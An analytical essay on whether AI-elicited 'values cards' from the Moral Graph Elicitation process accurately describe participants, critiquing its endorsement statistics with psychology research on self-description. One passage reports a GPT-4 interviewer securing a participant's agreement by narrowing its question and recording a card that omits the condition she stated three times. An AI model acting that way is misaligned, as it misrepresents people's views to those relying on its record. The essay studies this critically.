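# Testing whether a written value statement captures what guides a person's choices

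## How interviews produce written value statements, and what would make one correct

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT for advice on issues the public disagrees about, and the companies that train these systems have to decide what a good answer should take into account. Some projects ask ordinary people. They interview each person, often through a chatbot, and turn the conversation into a value articulation, a short written statement of what that person values in a kind of situation. The projects intend these statements to guide an AI system, so it matters whether each one describes the person accurately. If someone accepts a statement out of politeness, or because it would suit nearly anybody, a system that follows it may be following the interviewer's wording rather than the person's values.

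The easiest check is to ask people whether the statement fits them. Harder checks test whether people pick their own statement out of a set, whether a second interview yields the same statement, and whether the statement predicts their later decisions. To know what any of these checks could establish, one has to know what the statement asserts about a person, which requires looking at how an interview produces it.

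The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, developed a well-documented process of this kind, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), with support from an OpenAI grant programme. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a trial with 500 Americans recruited to match the national population in age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviewed the participants. They then judged which of the resulting statements were wiser than others, and those judgements form the "moral graph".

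### From a scenario to a card

A participant begins by choosing one of three questions that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. The third is about the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

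Most people answer with a goal, a rule or a slogan, but MGE is meant to elicit the criteria they pay attention to when making a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues call each of these criteria an attentional policy. They draw on theories that treat choosing as a series of small acceptances and rejections, in which a person narrows the options by looking for certain things. Someone advising the girl might look for ways to empathise with her, while someone else might look for older people in her life who could guide her. Both might say that they value "care", so that word alone would not show how their attentional policies differ.

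The chatbot has four lines of questioning to get from slogans to attentional policies. It usually starts by asking about similar choices, and what the person attends to when choosing by the value they have begun to describe. If the reply is a rule, it can ask what good the rule is meant to protect, and what the person looks at when deciding that the rule is right. If the person is stuck, it can ask for a story about a time when they lived by this value or one like it. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.

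These questions draw on different evidence. A remembered episode at least concerns something the participant did, while an answer about a role model concerns someone else's conduct. A statement based on a role model may describe what the participant hopes to become, but it has the same form as one based on a remembered episode.

Once the chatbot has a list of criteria, it is instructed to check that they are not merely instrumental, meaning useful only for making the choice. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend. Whether the restaurant is open is a merely practical criterion, but whether it allows the intimacy the person values in friendship concerns something they want to honour. An attentional policy of this second kind is constitutive, meaning that the person regards attending to it as part of living well.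 Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is somewhat vague, and they do not defend it there.

A separate prompt then turns the constitutive policies into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person attends to. The participant can ask for changes until satisfied. (If the system matches the value to one that another participant has already expressed, it shows the existing card instead.) In the designers' earlier account, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the conversation also continues until the person is satisfied with the result.

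The 2024 paper prints one interview in full. The participant had chosen the abortion scenario, and she first answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she replied with a commandment. It then asked about a hard decision in which her faith had guided her, and she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She wrote that she was already a Christian then but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself, and that her views had since changed. When asked what stood out for her in moments of reflection, she mentioned thinking of how others would feel, how scared she had been, and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. She then brought up the Bible as a guide. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with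 her values, and she agreed.

The card that followed is titled "Religious Adherence" and summarized as "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." It lists four attentional policies: situations in which the user's beliefs guide a decision, feelings of "loyalty and blessing" that come with keeping to religious principles, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of departing from them.

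She answered "Yes exactly", but said the card applied only if the person was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She still said no. It then asked whether the card was right for her own dealings with ChatGPT, and she said it was, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value without having changed the card's wording.

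The card omits the condition she stated three times and her concern for how others would feel. It mentions loyalty and blessing, which appear nowhere in her messages. In the one past decision she described, her faith did not settle the matter. None of the questions was directly about whether attending to these things was part of living well or a means to something else. The closest was the question about confidence, which if anything is about usefulness. The chatbot's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the process, which is to pool cards from many people to steer a shared model. One transcript cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a participant can finish the interview and agree to a card while still objecting to what it covers.

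Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute listed "leading the witness" among the risks, meaning that the chatbot might inspire people with cards that do not represent their true position. The chatbot is also meant to steer participants in some cases. When a participant offers what the Institute regards as a bad value, such as white supremacy, the chatbot is supposed to look for a relatable motive underneath, such as protecting one's community, until the participant agrees that the card captures it. The motive may be real, but a card that records it and omits the original value gives an incomplete account of what guides that person's choices.

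### An invented card, and four claims within it

An example with fewer complications helps to separate what a card asserts. Bridget is an invented person who supervises the evening shift at a parcel depot. Suppose that a chatbot has interviewed her about a manager whose staff keep making mistakes, and has written this card, also invented:

> **Room to Own It**
>
> Help people find and fix their own mistakes, so that the work stays theirs.
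>
> - MOMENTS when someone senses that something is off but has not yet said so
> - QUESTIONS that let a person find the fault before I name it
> - SIGNS that my help is turning into taking over
> - PRIDE that people show in a repair they made themselves

Bridget's card is about her own conduct, whereas "Religious Adherence" is an instruction to ChatGPT. The cards in Klingefjord and colleagues' paper take both forms. The researchers ask people which values they themselves would use in responding, but acknowledge that a language model will be using them, and that the best values for a model may differ from the best values for a person. Bridget, for example, might want an assistant to tell her bluntly where she has gone wrong, but never treat her staff that way herself. Anyone who tests a card against behaviour therefore has to say whose behaviour it describes.

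Accepting the card as a true description of Bridget means accepting four claims: that she notices these things (attention), that she does so in this kind of situation, when someone on her shift has made a mistake (scope), that noticing them affects what she chooses (influence), and that she regards this way of attending to people as part of living well (worth).

The claim about influence can be true only if the claim about attention is, but otherwise one claim can be true while another is false. Bridget may notice that she is taking over and do it anyway because she is short of time. Then the claim about attention is true and the claim about influence is false. Or she may behave as the card describes with new recruits but never with colleagues of her own rank. Then the card is right about her attention and its influence, but its scope is too broad. The participant with the "Religious Adherence"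 card complained that it was too broad in this way.

Worth is the hardest to check from outside. Suppose Bridget lets people correct their own work because they then repeat the error less often, and she would switch to a checklist if checklists worked better. Her criteria are instrumental, so they are not values by MGE's definition, but on an ordinary evening she would act like a supervisor for whom they were values. To tell the two apart, a tester would need a situation in which the practical benefit disappears, such as a mistake by someone who is leaving the company that night. In the reverse case, which is perhaps more familiar, Bridget sincerely believes that leaving people room is part of being a good person to work for, but she redoes their work every evening.

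Three of Bridget's decisions from the months after the interview will test her card. In each, she can ask the person to look again or fix the mistake herself. Suppose also that a hundred other supervisors have read the same descriptions and said what they would do.

| Situation | What the card points to | What most supervisors choose | What Bridget did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rota: an apprentice has left a gap in next month's rota | Ask him to look again | Ask him to look again | Asked him to look again |
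| The report: a colleague's report, due tomorrow, has a wrong total | Ask her to look again | Correct the total | Asked her to look again |
| The pallet: a loader has mis-sorted a pallet, and the lorry leaves in twenty minutes | Ask him to look again | Re-sort the pallet | Re-sorted the pallet |

The second column already involves some interpretation, because a card lists things to notice and someone has to work out which option a person who noticed them would take. This is fairly easy with Bridget's card but would be much harder with "Religious Adherence", because that card does not specify what the user's religion requires.

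### Two readings of "correct"

Whether the pallet shows that Bridget's card is wrong depends on what a card is meant to be. On a descriptive reading, it describes something that guided her choices before the interview. Much of what Klingefjord and colleagues write fits this reading. They say the interview is used to "uncover" values, and they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", a definition they credit to the philosopher Charles Taylor. They also argue that their cards are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because people learn what to pay attention to when following a value only by living by it regularly.

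On this reading, Bridget's re-sorting the pallet is evidence against the card, but weak evidence, because it happened once and she may have had a bad evening. If she re-sorts pallets whenever a lorry is about to leave, and only then, the card needs a condition about time pressure. If she usually takes over, with or without a deadline, the card misdescribes her, even if she endorsed it warmly.

Taylor's own work suggests a different reading. His *What is human agency?*, which the MGE paper cites in a 1977 edition, starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires, such as wanting to be someone who wants certain things. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains that Taylor adds a distinction between weak and strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, a person weighs what they happen to want, as when choosing between vanilla and strawberry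 ice cream. In strong evaluation, they rank their desires by worth, as higher or lower, noble or base. For example, someone who sees a child drowning would think less of themselves for wanting to finish an ice cream more than to rescue the child, rather than finding rescue only slightly preferable. MGE's account of a "meaningful choice" repeats Taylor's list of contrasts almost word for word.

Finding words for such things may also change them. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Taylor argues that people who acquire a richer vocabulary for their emotions come to have a richer emotional life as well as better descriptions of it. He rejects the view that the words only label feelings that would be there without them. He discusses desires as well as feelings, so his argument extends easily to a values card. Before the interview, Bridget may have had only a vague discomfort about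 doing other people's work for them. The card gives her a phrase for that discomfort and something to watch for, so some of what it describes may exist because she has read it.

On this reading, a card can still be wrong even if Bridget adopts it. For example, the chatbot may give her a flattering phrase that distorts what had been bothering her. As Meijer documents, Taylor was wary of the word "value" because he worried that it makes our values sound like our own creations, based only on our having chosen them. In later work he insisted that strong evaluations respond to some reality and can get it wrong.

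A strong evaluation sets a standard by which a person judges their own desires, and people can fall short of standards they really hold. Bridget may therefore have failed to live up to an accurate card when she re-sorted the pallet. Her reaction is important evidence. If she is annoyed with herself and calls the loader over the next time, the card expresses something she is committed to. If she keeps taking over and it never troubles her, she probably never adopted that commitment.

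The shaping reading risks excusing every miss as a lapse, so that no card ever has to be withdrawn. MGE's definition limits this excuse by requiring that the criteria be *used in choice*. A card whose criteria never affect anything Bridget decides does not record a value in MGE's sense, even if she finds it moving. The shaping reading can therefore explain only why a person's conduct sometimes departs from a true card.

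It also complicates the timing of any test. Decisions Bridget made before the interview bear only on the descriptive reading, since the card could not have influenced them. How well the card fits her later decisions depends on both how accurately it described her and how much it changed her. If it fits her later decisions but not her earlier ones, the interview may have shaped her, or she may be trying to act consistently with what she told the chatbot. A tester who collects only later decisions cannot separate accurate description from influence. The difference between what Bridget does and the standard she holds also matters for an AI system that works from the card. With twenty minutes to go, an assistant built to do as Bridget does would help her re-sort the pallet, and one built to hold her to her standard might suggest that she call the loader.

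### Reliability, validity, baselines and swapped cards

A card can be tested for reliability, which in psychological measurement means consistency. If Bridget sits a second interview three weeks later and nothing important has changed for her, a reliable process should produce much the same card. The second card might differ, though, because the chatbot makes up its questions as it goes along and she may remember a different story that day. Comparing the cards also requires a rule for when two cards count as the same. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote a strict rule for comparing different people's cards. Among other conditions, it requires that a person following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier rule required only that the two cards lead to the same choices in the same situation. Bridget's two cards could pass the looser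 rule and fail the stricter one, so a reliability figure means little unless readers know which rule was used.

Validity is whether the card describes what it is supposed to describe. A process can be reliable without being valid. A chatbot that wrote a card about kindness for everybody would give Bridget the same card every time, and the card would reveal nothing about her. One kind of validity, predictive validity, is how well the card forecasts something a tester observes later, in this case a decision.

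A prediction score is hard to interpret without a baseline, the score that a simpler method would get. Bridget's card correctly predicts her decisions about the rota and the report but not the pallet, so it scores two out of three. The majority baseline, which guesses that Bridget will do what most supervisors do, also scores two out of three, but it is right about the rota and the pallet and wrong about the report. The two methods disagree only on the report and the pallet, and each gets one of them right. Three decisions are far too few to show which method predicts better. A real test would need many decisions on which the card and the majority disagree.

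A card can beat the baseline without capturing anything specific to Bridget. The human judge or language model making the predictions already has a good deal of common sense about supervisors and warehouses, and a pleasantly worded card may simply prompt them to use it. To check for this, the tester replaces "Room to Own It" with another participant's card and has the same predictor predict the same decisions again. If the predictions are just as accurate, it makes no difference whose card is used. The replacement should come from someone who was interviewed about the same scenario, because Bridget's card could beat one about grieving or prayer merely by being about work.

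## What deployed projects report about endorsement

Most of the published evidence that MGE's cards fit people comes from asking the people themselves. Participants in the 2023 trial answered very favourably. Four of the trial's percentages fall between 89 and 97, but each measures something different, and they may not all be based on the same participants.

The interview was part of a session that took a median of fifteen minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants six cards and asked them which would be wise to apply in the scenario they had chosen. Participants then read three short stories by GPT-4, each about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Afterwards they answered a survey on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers counted both 4 and 5 as agreement, so someone who found the result roughly right counted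 the same as someone who found it exactly right.

One of the four figures concerns canonical cards, each of which stands for several people's cards that the system has judged to express the same value.

| Figure | What it records | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | The participant reached a values card | Everyone in the trial |
| 89.1% | The participant felt well represented by the process | Survey respondents |
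| 89% | The participant thought their card's position in the moral graph was fair | All participants, or only those whose card others judged less wise |
| 95% | The participant felt that the canonical card represented them well | Apparently those whose card the system had merged |

### The main survey question

The 97% completion rate shows that GPT-4 could get nearly everyone to a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", but a finished card may still be a poor fit. If the 3% without a card did not answer the survey, the 89.1% who felt well represented are a share of about 485 people, or about 86% of all 500.

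The survey's question about representation was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Of the four claims a card makes about a person (attention, scope, influence and worth), this question mainly concerns worth. Bridget, the invented depot supervisor, could sincerely answer 5 even if she redoes her staff's work every evening, because she does care about leaving people room. The question does not cover whether she notices the things on her card, or whether noticing them changes what she decides.

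The question also covers more than a participant's own card. Participants had "voted for" other people's cards and for transitions between them, and they naturally voted for the ones they liked. Someone whose own card was mediocre could reasonably give a 4 after picking two excellent cards from the pool.

Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model score each participant's first reply for how ideological it was, sorted the replies into three groups and compared the groups' average answers to the survey question. They thought strongly ideological people might feel the chatbot was trying to convert them. They found no correlation, which they present as evidence that the process is robust against slogans. The result does count against the worry that MGE pleases only people who already talk like a values card. But it lends little support to the cards, because nearly everyone agreed, which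 left little variation for anything to correlate with, and participants inclined to agree with whatever card they got would have produced the same result.

*OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the same trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, reports that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did. It also states that people felt the cards represented what they cared about better than their own first responses had. This is a more demanding test than rating the card alone, but the first responses are a weak comparison because people typed them before anyone had asked them to explain what they meant.

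In the same account, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and many said they left with a better idea of what was important to them. The Institute counts this as a benefit, and it may well be one, but it makes the endorsement harder to interpret. A person whose idea of their values has just changed may be recognising something they had never put into words, or may be adopting an attractive idea that the chatbot suggested. In either case, they would say in the survey that the card expressed what they cared about.

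Small changes of wording can also make a result sound stronger. The Institute writes in its summary that 75% of participants gained substantial respect "for those across the political divide". But further down, it says the survey asked whether participants had gained respect for other participants on seeing their values, and Klingefjord and colleagues report the 75.2% in those terms. Gaining respect for someone who wrote an appealing card is a weaker result than gaining respect for a political opponent.

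### About 485 cards become 85

If 97% of 500 people reached a card, the trial produced about 485 cards, but the final moral graph contained 85. Klingefjord and colleagues explain the reduction in an appendix. The pool of canonical cards starts empty. After each interview, the system drafts a card. Before showing the participant any card, it turns the draft's list of attentional policies into an embedding, a set of numbers that places similar texts close together, and looks for canonical cards nearby. A language model then judges whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card. Otherwise, the participant's own card joins the pool.

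Every canonical card therefore began in one person's interview. If each participant contributed one card and the graph includes every canonical card, then at most 85 people had a card from their own interview, and at least 400, or 82%, had a card from somebody else's. But the graph may leave out cards that nobody linked to any other, in which case there were more canonical cards and the share of people with somebody else's card was lower.

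Another count in the paper gives a similar result. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and these covered 20 distinct values. Even if all 20 cards came from this group, at least 40 of the 60 people had a card from another person's interview. The Institute announced that it was releasing data about participants and their contributions, and an export of the moral graph. A record of whose interview produced each card and everyone the system later assigned it to would allow an exact count instead of these estimates.

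The procedure also gives early participants more influence over the wording, because the first person to express a value supplies the text that later people with a similar value receive. Suppose Bridget comes late in the trial, when an earlier participant's card, "Learning from Mistakes", is already in the pool. The card mentions questions that help someone find an error and the pride people take in fixing it. It does not mention signs that she is starting to take over instead of helping, which were the reason she told the chatbot her story. She would probably still say the card represents her well, since everything on it is true of her. If she never saw the draft that included those signs, she has no reason to notice that they are missing.

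Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of users felt their merged card represented them well, but give two accounts of when they asked. In one, they checked the merged cards with users "after the process". In the other, the participant sees the canonical card and answers "immediately". The timing matters because someone who answers at the end of the chat has just explained their value and is waiting to move on, while someone who answers later has had time to think but may have forgotten the details. The appendix gives the percentage but not the number of people it is based on.

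The 95% may mean that the merging was accurate. The system used the strict matching rule, which requires identical attention. The 85 values across three scenarios average about 28 per scenario, which leaves a fair amount of room for difference. People who discuss the same question for a few minutes may well arrive at the same concerns.

The other reading is that people accept cards that are merely similar to their own. The strict rule was an instruction to a language model, which could have applied it leniently. The rule also required that a person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The model was therefore partly predicting acceptance, and the 95% partly measures how well it did so. I think the figure shows that merging seldom produced a card that people found objectionable, which is useful to know for a process that must combine hundreds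 of interviews. It doesn't show whether merging preserved what was particular to each person. To test that, the researchers could have shown participants a nearby canonical card that the model had rejected as a match. If 95% accepted that one too, the original figure would not support the merging at all.

The researchers believe that further changes could bring acceptance up to 99%, such as using the approval data to adjust the embeddings, which would train the system to choose cards that people approve of. Acceptance would probably rise, but it would become a worse check on accuracy, because people would approve a widely appealing card whether or not it matched the interview.

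It may not be clear which part of a card people approve. In a talk about the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues tell listeners to focus on the attentional policies and ignore the title and description, which are generated and "not super important". The merging system also compares only the policies. But participants see the whole card with its title at the top, and may say yes to the title "Learning from Mistakes" without weighing each line below it.

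### Cards from other scenarios

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether cards generalise across scenarios. They reasoned that if a card about homework were useful only for homework, people advising on abortion would not select it. Each participant saw six cards, drawn from their own scenario and the other two, and selected those they thought wise to apply in their own. When shown a card from their own scenario, participants selected it 38.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for cards from other scenarios.

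The result fits that reading. One of the collected criteria was to find opportunities for a person to see their life through the eyes of someone older. It could guide a reply to the girl considering an abortion, and perhaps also one to the parent. A value that guides a person in only one situation would be of little use to an AI system that has to answer millions of different questions.

The nearly identical selection rate fits equally well with the explanation that cards transfer between scenarios because they contain little that is specific to any one scenario. An instruction to help the user reflect and consider their feelings would suit almost any request for advice. The same researchers also want cards to be fine-grained, with clear guidance on which behaviour fits a value and when it applies. A card can be both general and fine-grained, but the selection rate does not show that these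 cards were both.

The way the system chose the cards, described in a footnote, weakens the result for either purpose. The system took the twelve cards with the highest rate of votes per showing and the twelve newest, ranked them by how close they were to the participant's own value, and displayed the top six. Half the candidates were therefore already popular. A card from another scenario appeared only if it resembled what the participant had said, so the system had mostly filtered out obviously out-of-place cards before anyone could reject them. For example, the trial card "Igniting Curiosity" includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. It might look odd to someone thinking about abortion, but the system would have shown it mainly to people whose own cards were similar.

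If each participant saw six cards, cards were shown about 3,000 times at most, so chance could also hide a difference of a few percentage points. A random sample of cards from each scenario would have made a better test. The question was about wisdom, and a participant may think another person's card is wise without thinking it describes them. The result therefore cannot show how well people would tell their own card from someone else's.

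### How the published transcript was counted

The case of the participant with the "Religious Adherence" card shows how much a high endorsement rate can hide. A prompt had rated her first reply the most ideological of all the replies to the abortion question. Klingefjord and colleagues present her conversation as a success, in which the process "manages to gather" her constitutive attentional policies.

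She accepted the card only for use with fellow Christians. The chatbot got her final yes by narrowing its question without changing the card.

She counts towards the 97% because she reached a card. The transcript doesn't include her survey answers. She could honestly have given a high rating, since the card concerned her faith and she cared about that, but a five-point scale would not have let her add "only with fellow Christians".

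The merging step may also explain why her card mentions "loyalty and blessing", words she never used. The system shows an existing card whenever it finds a match, so the phrase could have come from another participant's interview. GPT-4 may instead have made it up, and the transcript doesn't show which happened.

Her card ended up in a branch of the graph about religion, where participants judged another card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. Under that card, ChatGPT would consider how a person relates to their own faith and what their conscience tells them. Klingefjord and colleagues cite this as a further move away from ideology. For this participant, it arguably moves towards what she objected to. She had said that encouraging a Muslim's relationship with Islam would violate her own faith, and that relationship is also a personal relationship with a faith.

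The 89% for fairness is supposed to cover cases like hers, but the researchers describe it in two ways. According to the main text, they showed participants their own card with two neighbours from the final graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and asked whether their card was in a fair position. In an appendix, the 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. These are different judgements, because a participant might accept a low position as the fair result of a vote and still prefer their own card. The groups also differ, because a card at the top of its branch has no wiser neighbour to show.

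If the appendix is correct, most people who saw a winning card in place of their own were happy to put it first. Their own cards could still be accurate, since people can admire a value they do not yet live by. But the result also suggests that many participants would have endorsed a fairly wide range of appealing cards, which matters for interpreting the other endorsement rates.

### The comparison with Pol.is

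A high rating means more if people rate some other process lower. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ran two comparison groups on Pol.is, a platform where participants submit short comments and vote on one another's. Each group had 300 Americans and was representative in the same way as the main sample. One group repeated Anthropic's exercise from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used Pol.is to gather public principles for a language model. This group saw the first 25 starting comments from Anthropic's exercise and the same prompt, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The other group discussed how ChatGPT should answer the abortion question, with 25 first replies from the MGE interviews as its starting comments.

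MGE scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. The comparison with Pol.is may also explain the awkward wording of the main survey question. People on Pol.is also submit comments and vote, so the researchers could ask both groups about values "submitted and voted for".

The second Pol.is group is the better comparison because it discussed the same topic as one of the MGE scenarios. But an MGE participant had a private conversation with an attentive chatbot, saw their thoughts rewritten in a polished format and could ask for changes, while a Pol.is participant read other people's raw comments, some of them presumably the slogans that MGE is designed to get past. Any of these differences could raise a participant's rating of how well the process represented them, as could the pleasure of having their opinion taken seriously. The comparison therefore supports the claim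 that Americans liked MGE more than Pol.is. It would be evidence that the card is accurate only if the extra satisfaction came from the card's content.

A reader of the researchers' online announcement, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, asked for data on what happens to the results when the process changes along "sensible-seeming axes". An obvious change would be to keep the interview but give some participants another person's card.

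*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that separately varied whether participants had an interview and whether they saw a visualization, then measured their trust in a process for making and voting on proposals. The visualization alone raised trust by 0.71 points on the study's scale. The interview alone raised it by 0.19 points, with a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.50, so it may have had no effect. Together they raised trust by about 0.37 points, less than the visualization alone. The experiment concerned collective decisions, so these effect sizes can't be assumed to apply to values cards. But trust clearly depended on how the process was presented, which is a reason not to treat a rating of the whole MGE process as a rating of the card.

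### Legitimacy and accuracy

Klingefjord and colleagues offer these figures mainly as evidence of legitimacy, rather than of each card's accuracy. They define legitimacy as requiring that the people affected by a model "should recognize and endorse" the values used to align it, so endorsement is much of what they mean by legitimacy. They distinguish input legitimacy, which depends on whether participants believe that the process consulted an appropriate group and counted its contributions properly, from output legitimacy, which depends on how good the results seem compared with those of other processes.

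There are good reasons to care about endorsement. A company that trains a model on public values needs the public to accept the result, and people are entitled to object to a statement made in their name. Also, if half the participants had said that their cards missed what they cared about, that would have been enough to show a serious problem without a subtler test.

Other researchers who measure legitimacy ask similar questions. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) measured input legitimacy by asking people whether all citizens could take part, whether "people like me" could voice their opinions, and whether people like them could influence the process. A person can agree with all three even if the official record misstates their opinion. For example, someone who speaks at a public meeting may be satisfied that everyone got a turn but never read the minutes.

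Answers to such questions also tend to be correlated. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), participants judged decisions about online content on five counts: satisfaction with the outcome, trust in the process, fairness, the institution's commitment, and whether it was the right body to decide. The five answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, a very high value for this measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks the same responses high or low. This justifies combining the five into one score, but it also suggests that people were largely expressing a single overall attitude. If answers to MGE's survey are similarly correlated, several favourable answers about representation, trust and contribution would provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

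The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that participants judged only the process and had never used a model trained on a moral graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike, and it writes that endorsement of the cards is "no guarantee" that people would endorse a model that follows them. Klingefjord and colleagues add that they did not ask whether an appropriate group had been consulted, and that full output legitimacy would depend on what people think of the model's behaviour.

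The Institute planned to generate replies from the cards and ask participants whether the replies represented their values as they had meant them. This check would reveal more than another survey about the cards. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card might have noticed the missing condition at once if she had seen ChatGPT encourage a Buddhist to keep to his practice. The Institute also hoped to run the process worldwide with 100 cases instead of three. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, generating synthetic data to fine-tune an open-source model.

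A high endorsement rate is stronger evidence of accuracy when people rarely accept inaccurate cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants accept 95% of accurate cards and 30% of inaccurate ones. An overall rate of 89.1% would then mean that about 91% of the cards were accurate. If the inaccurate cards were plausible and pleasantly worded, so that people accepted 85% of them, the same overall rate would mean that only about 41% of all the cards were accurate. The trial's published figures do not include the acceptance rate for inaccurate cards, so they are compatible with either case.

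## Why people accept descriptions of themselves

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how readily people accept generic or false descriptions of themselves. These studies used personality sketches and survey answers rather than values cards.

### The same sketch for 39 students

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes a demonstration with the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They took a personality test he had devised, and a week later he gave each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody could see a neighbour's copy.

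Forer asked the 39 students to rate, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of its 13 statements as true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted about ten, but they accepted some statements more readily than others. All but one student agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

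The students also rated the test itself, and across the class these ratings had no significant relationship with the number of statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings of a sketch are likely to mislead more than ratings of each statement. This is a reason to ask Bridget about each line of her card as well as the whole card.

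Forer argued that the students accepted the statements because they were true of nearly everybody. He called testing a description by asking the person it describes "personal validation", and argued that this method is useless when the description would fit most people. The students may have been right that the statements described them, but they mistook a true statement for a discovery about them in particular and credited the test with it. Because Forer gave nobody a genuine profile, his demonstration cannot show whether the students would have rated one higher.

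### What makes a description easy to accept

Later researchers named this tendency the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to offer a little something for everybody. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the experiments that followed Forer's, most of them with university students. Several conditions that raised acceptance in those experiments are also present when someone reads a values card.

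One reason people accept a description of themselves is that they believe it is personal. Snyder and Larson gave people a general sketch, telling some that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate, and most later experiments found the same. People also accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones, especially if they score high on a measure of the need for social approval. Values cards are nearly always favourable, and MGE's chatbot looks for a relatable motive even behind a value that its designers consider bad.

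The supposed source of the sketch mattered less. In one of Snyder's experiments, people rated the same sketch an average of 4.36 when they thought it came from an interview and 4.22 when they thought it came from an objective personality test, but other researchers found no reliable difference between methods. It also made little difference whether people thought a computer or a human had scored their answers.

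More recent studies involving AI have found similar results. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants read fictitious predictions about their behaviour that supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality assessment, and they generally found all three convincing. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people judged such predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were positive. Unlike values cards, though, these predictions were not based on anything the person had said.

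This difference is the main reason not to apply the Barnum results directly. "Religious Adherence" would not fit everybody, and a participant who had talked only about older relatives would probably have rejected it. Dickson and Kelly themselves object to the idea that people are simply gullible. People accept Barnum statements partly because the statements fit them and partly because they have nothing to compare the statements with. When feedback is specific, people can often tell true from false.

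The wording of the question also matters. Greene found that students who rated a general sketch as accurate did not rate it as describing them as unique individuals when he asked about that separately. In a later experiment, Harris and Greene gave people a Barnum sketch, genuine feedback from a personality inventory, and feedback based on the reverse of their scores. People rated the Barnum sketch as the most accurate but the least individual. An MGE survey could add a question such as "Would this card fit most people who answered the same question?" If Bridget says yes, her endorsement may be sincere, but the card captures little that distinguishes her from other supervisors.

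Two further findings in the review bear on a process like MGE. The first is that clients' praise can reward clinicians for vague, general interpretations even more than for accurate, specific ones. A system that learned from participants' approval, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest theirs could, would face the same incentive. In the second, Delaney and Woodyard gave people astrological profiles that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. Those with the "high" profiles then rated themselves higher on these traits in a personality inventory. Whether they went on to behave differently is unknown. Still, a person who endorses a card a few minutes after reading it may already be describing themselves in its terms.

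### Arguing for the opposite opinion

Unlike an astrology book, a values card is based on what the person has just said, so we might expect people to catch mistakes in it more easily. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested something similar by falsifying people's own answers to a survey of moral opinions.

Researchers recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles on a scale from 1 to 9. The others rated 12 statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The survey covered two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that hid reversed versions underneath. When participants folded this page over the back of the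 clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were beside statements that now had the opposite meaning. For example, someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to.

The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter restated each position in the form "so you do agree that...?" Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, counting those they recognised only when questioned afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals.

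The participants had opinions on these questions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals, and those who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more than the rest. Politically active participants did notice more of the changes to statements about current issues.

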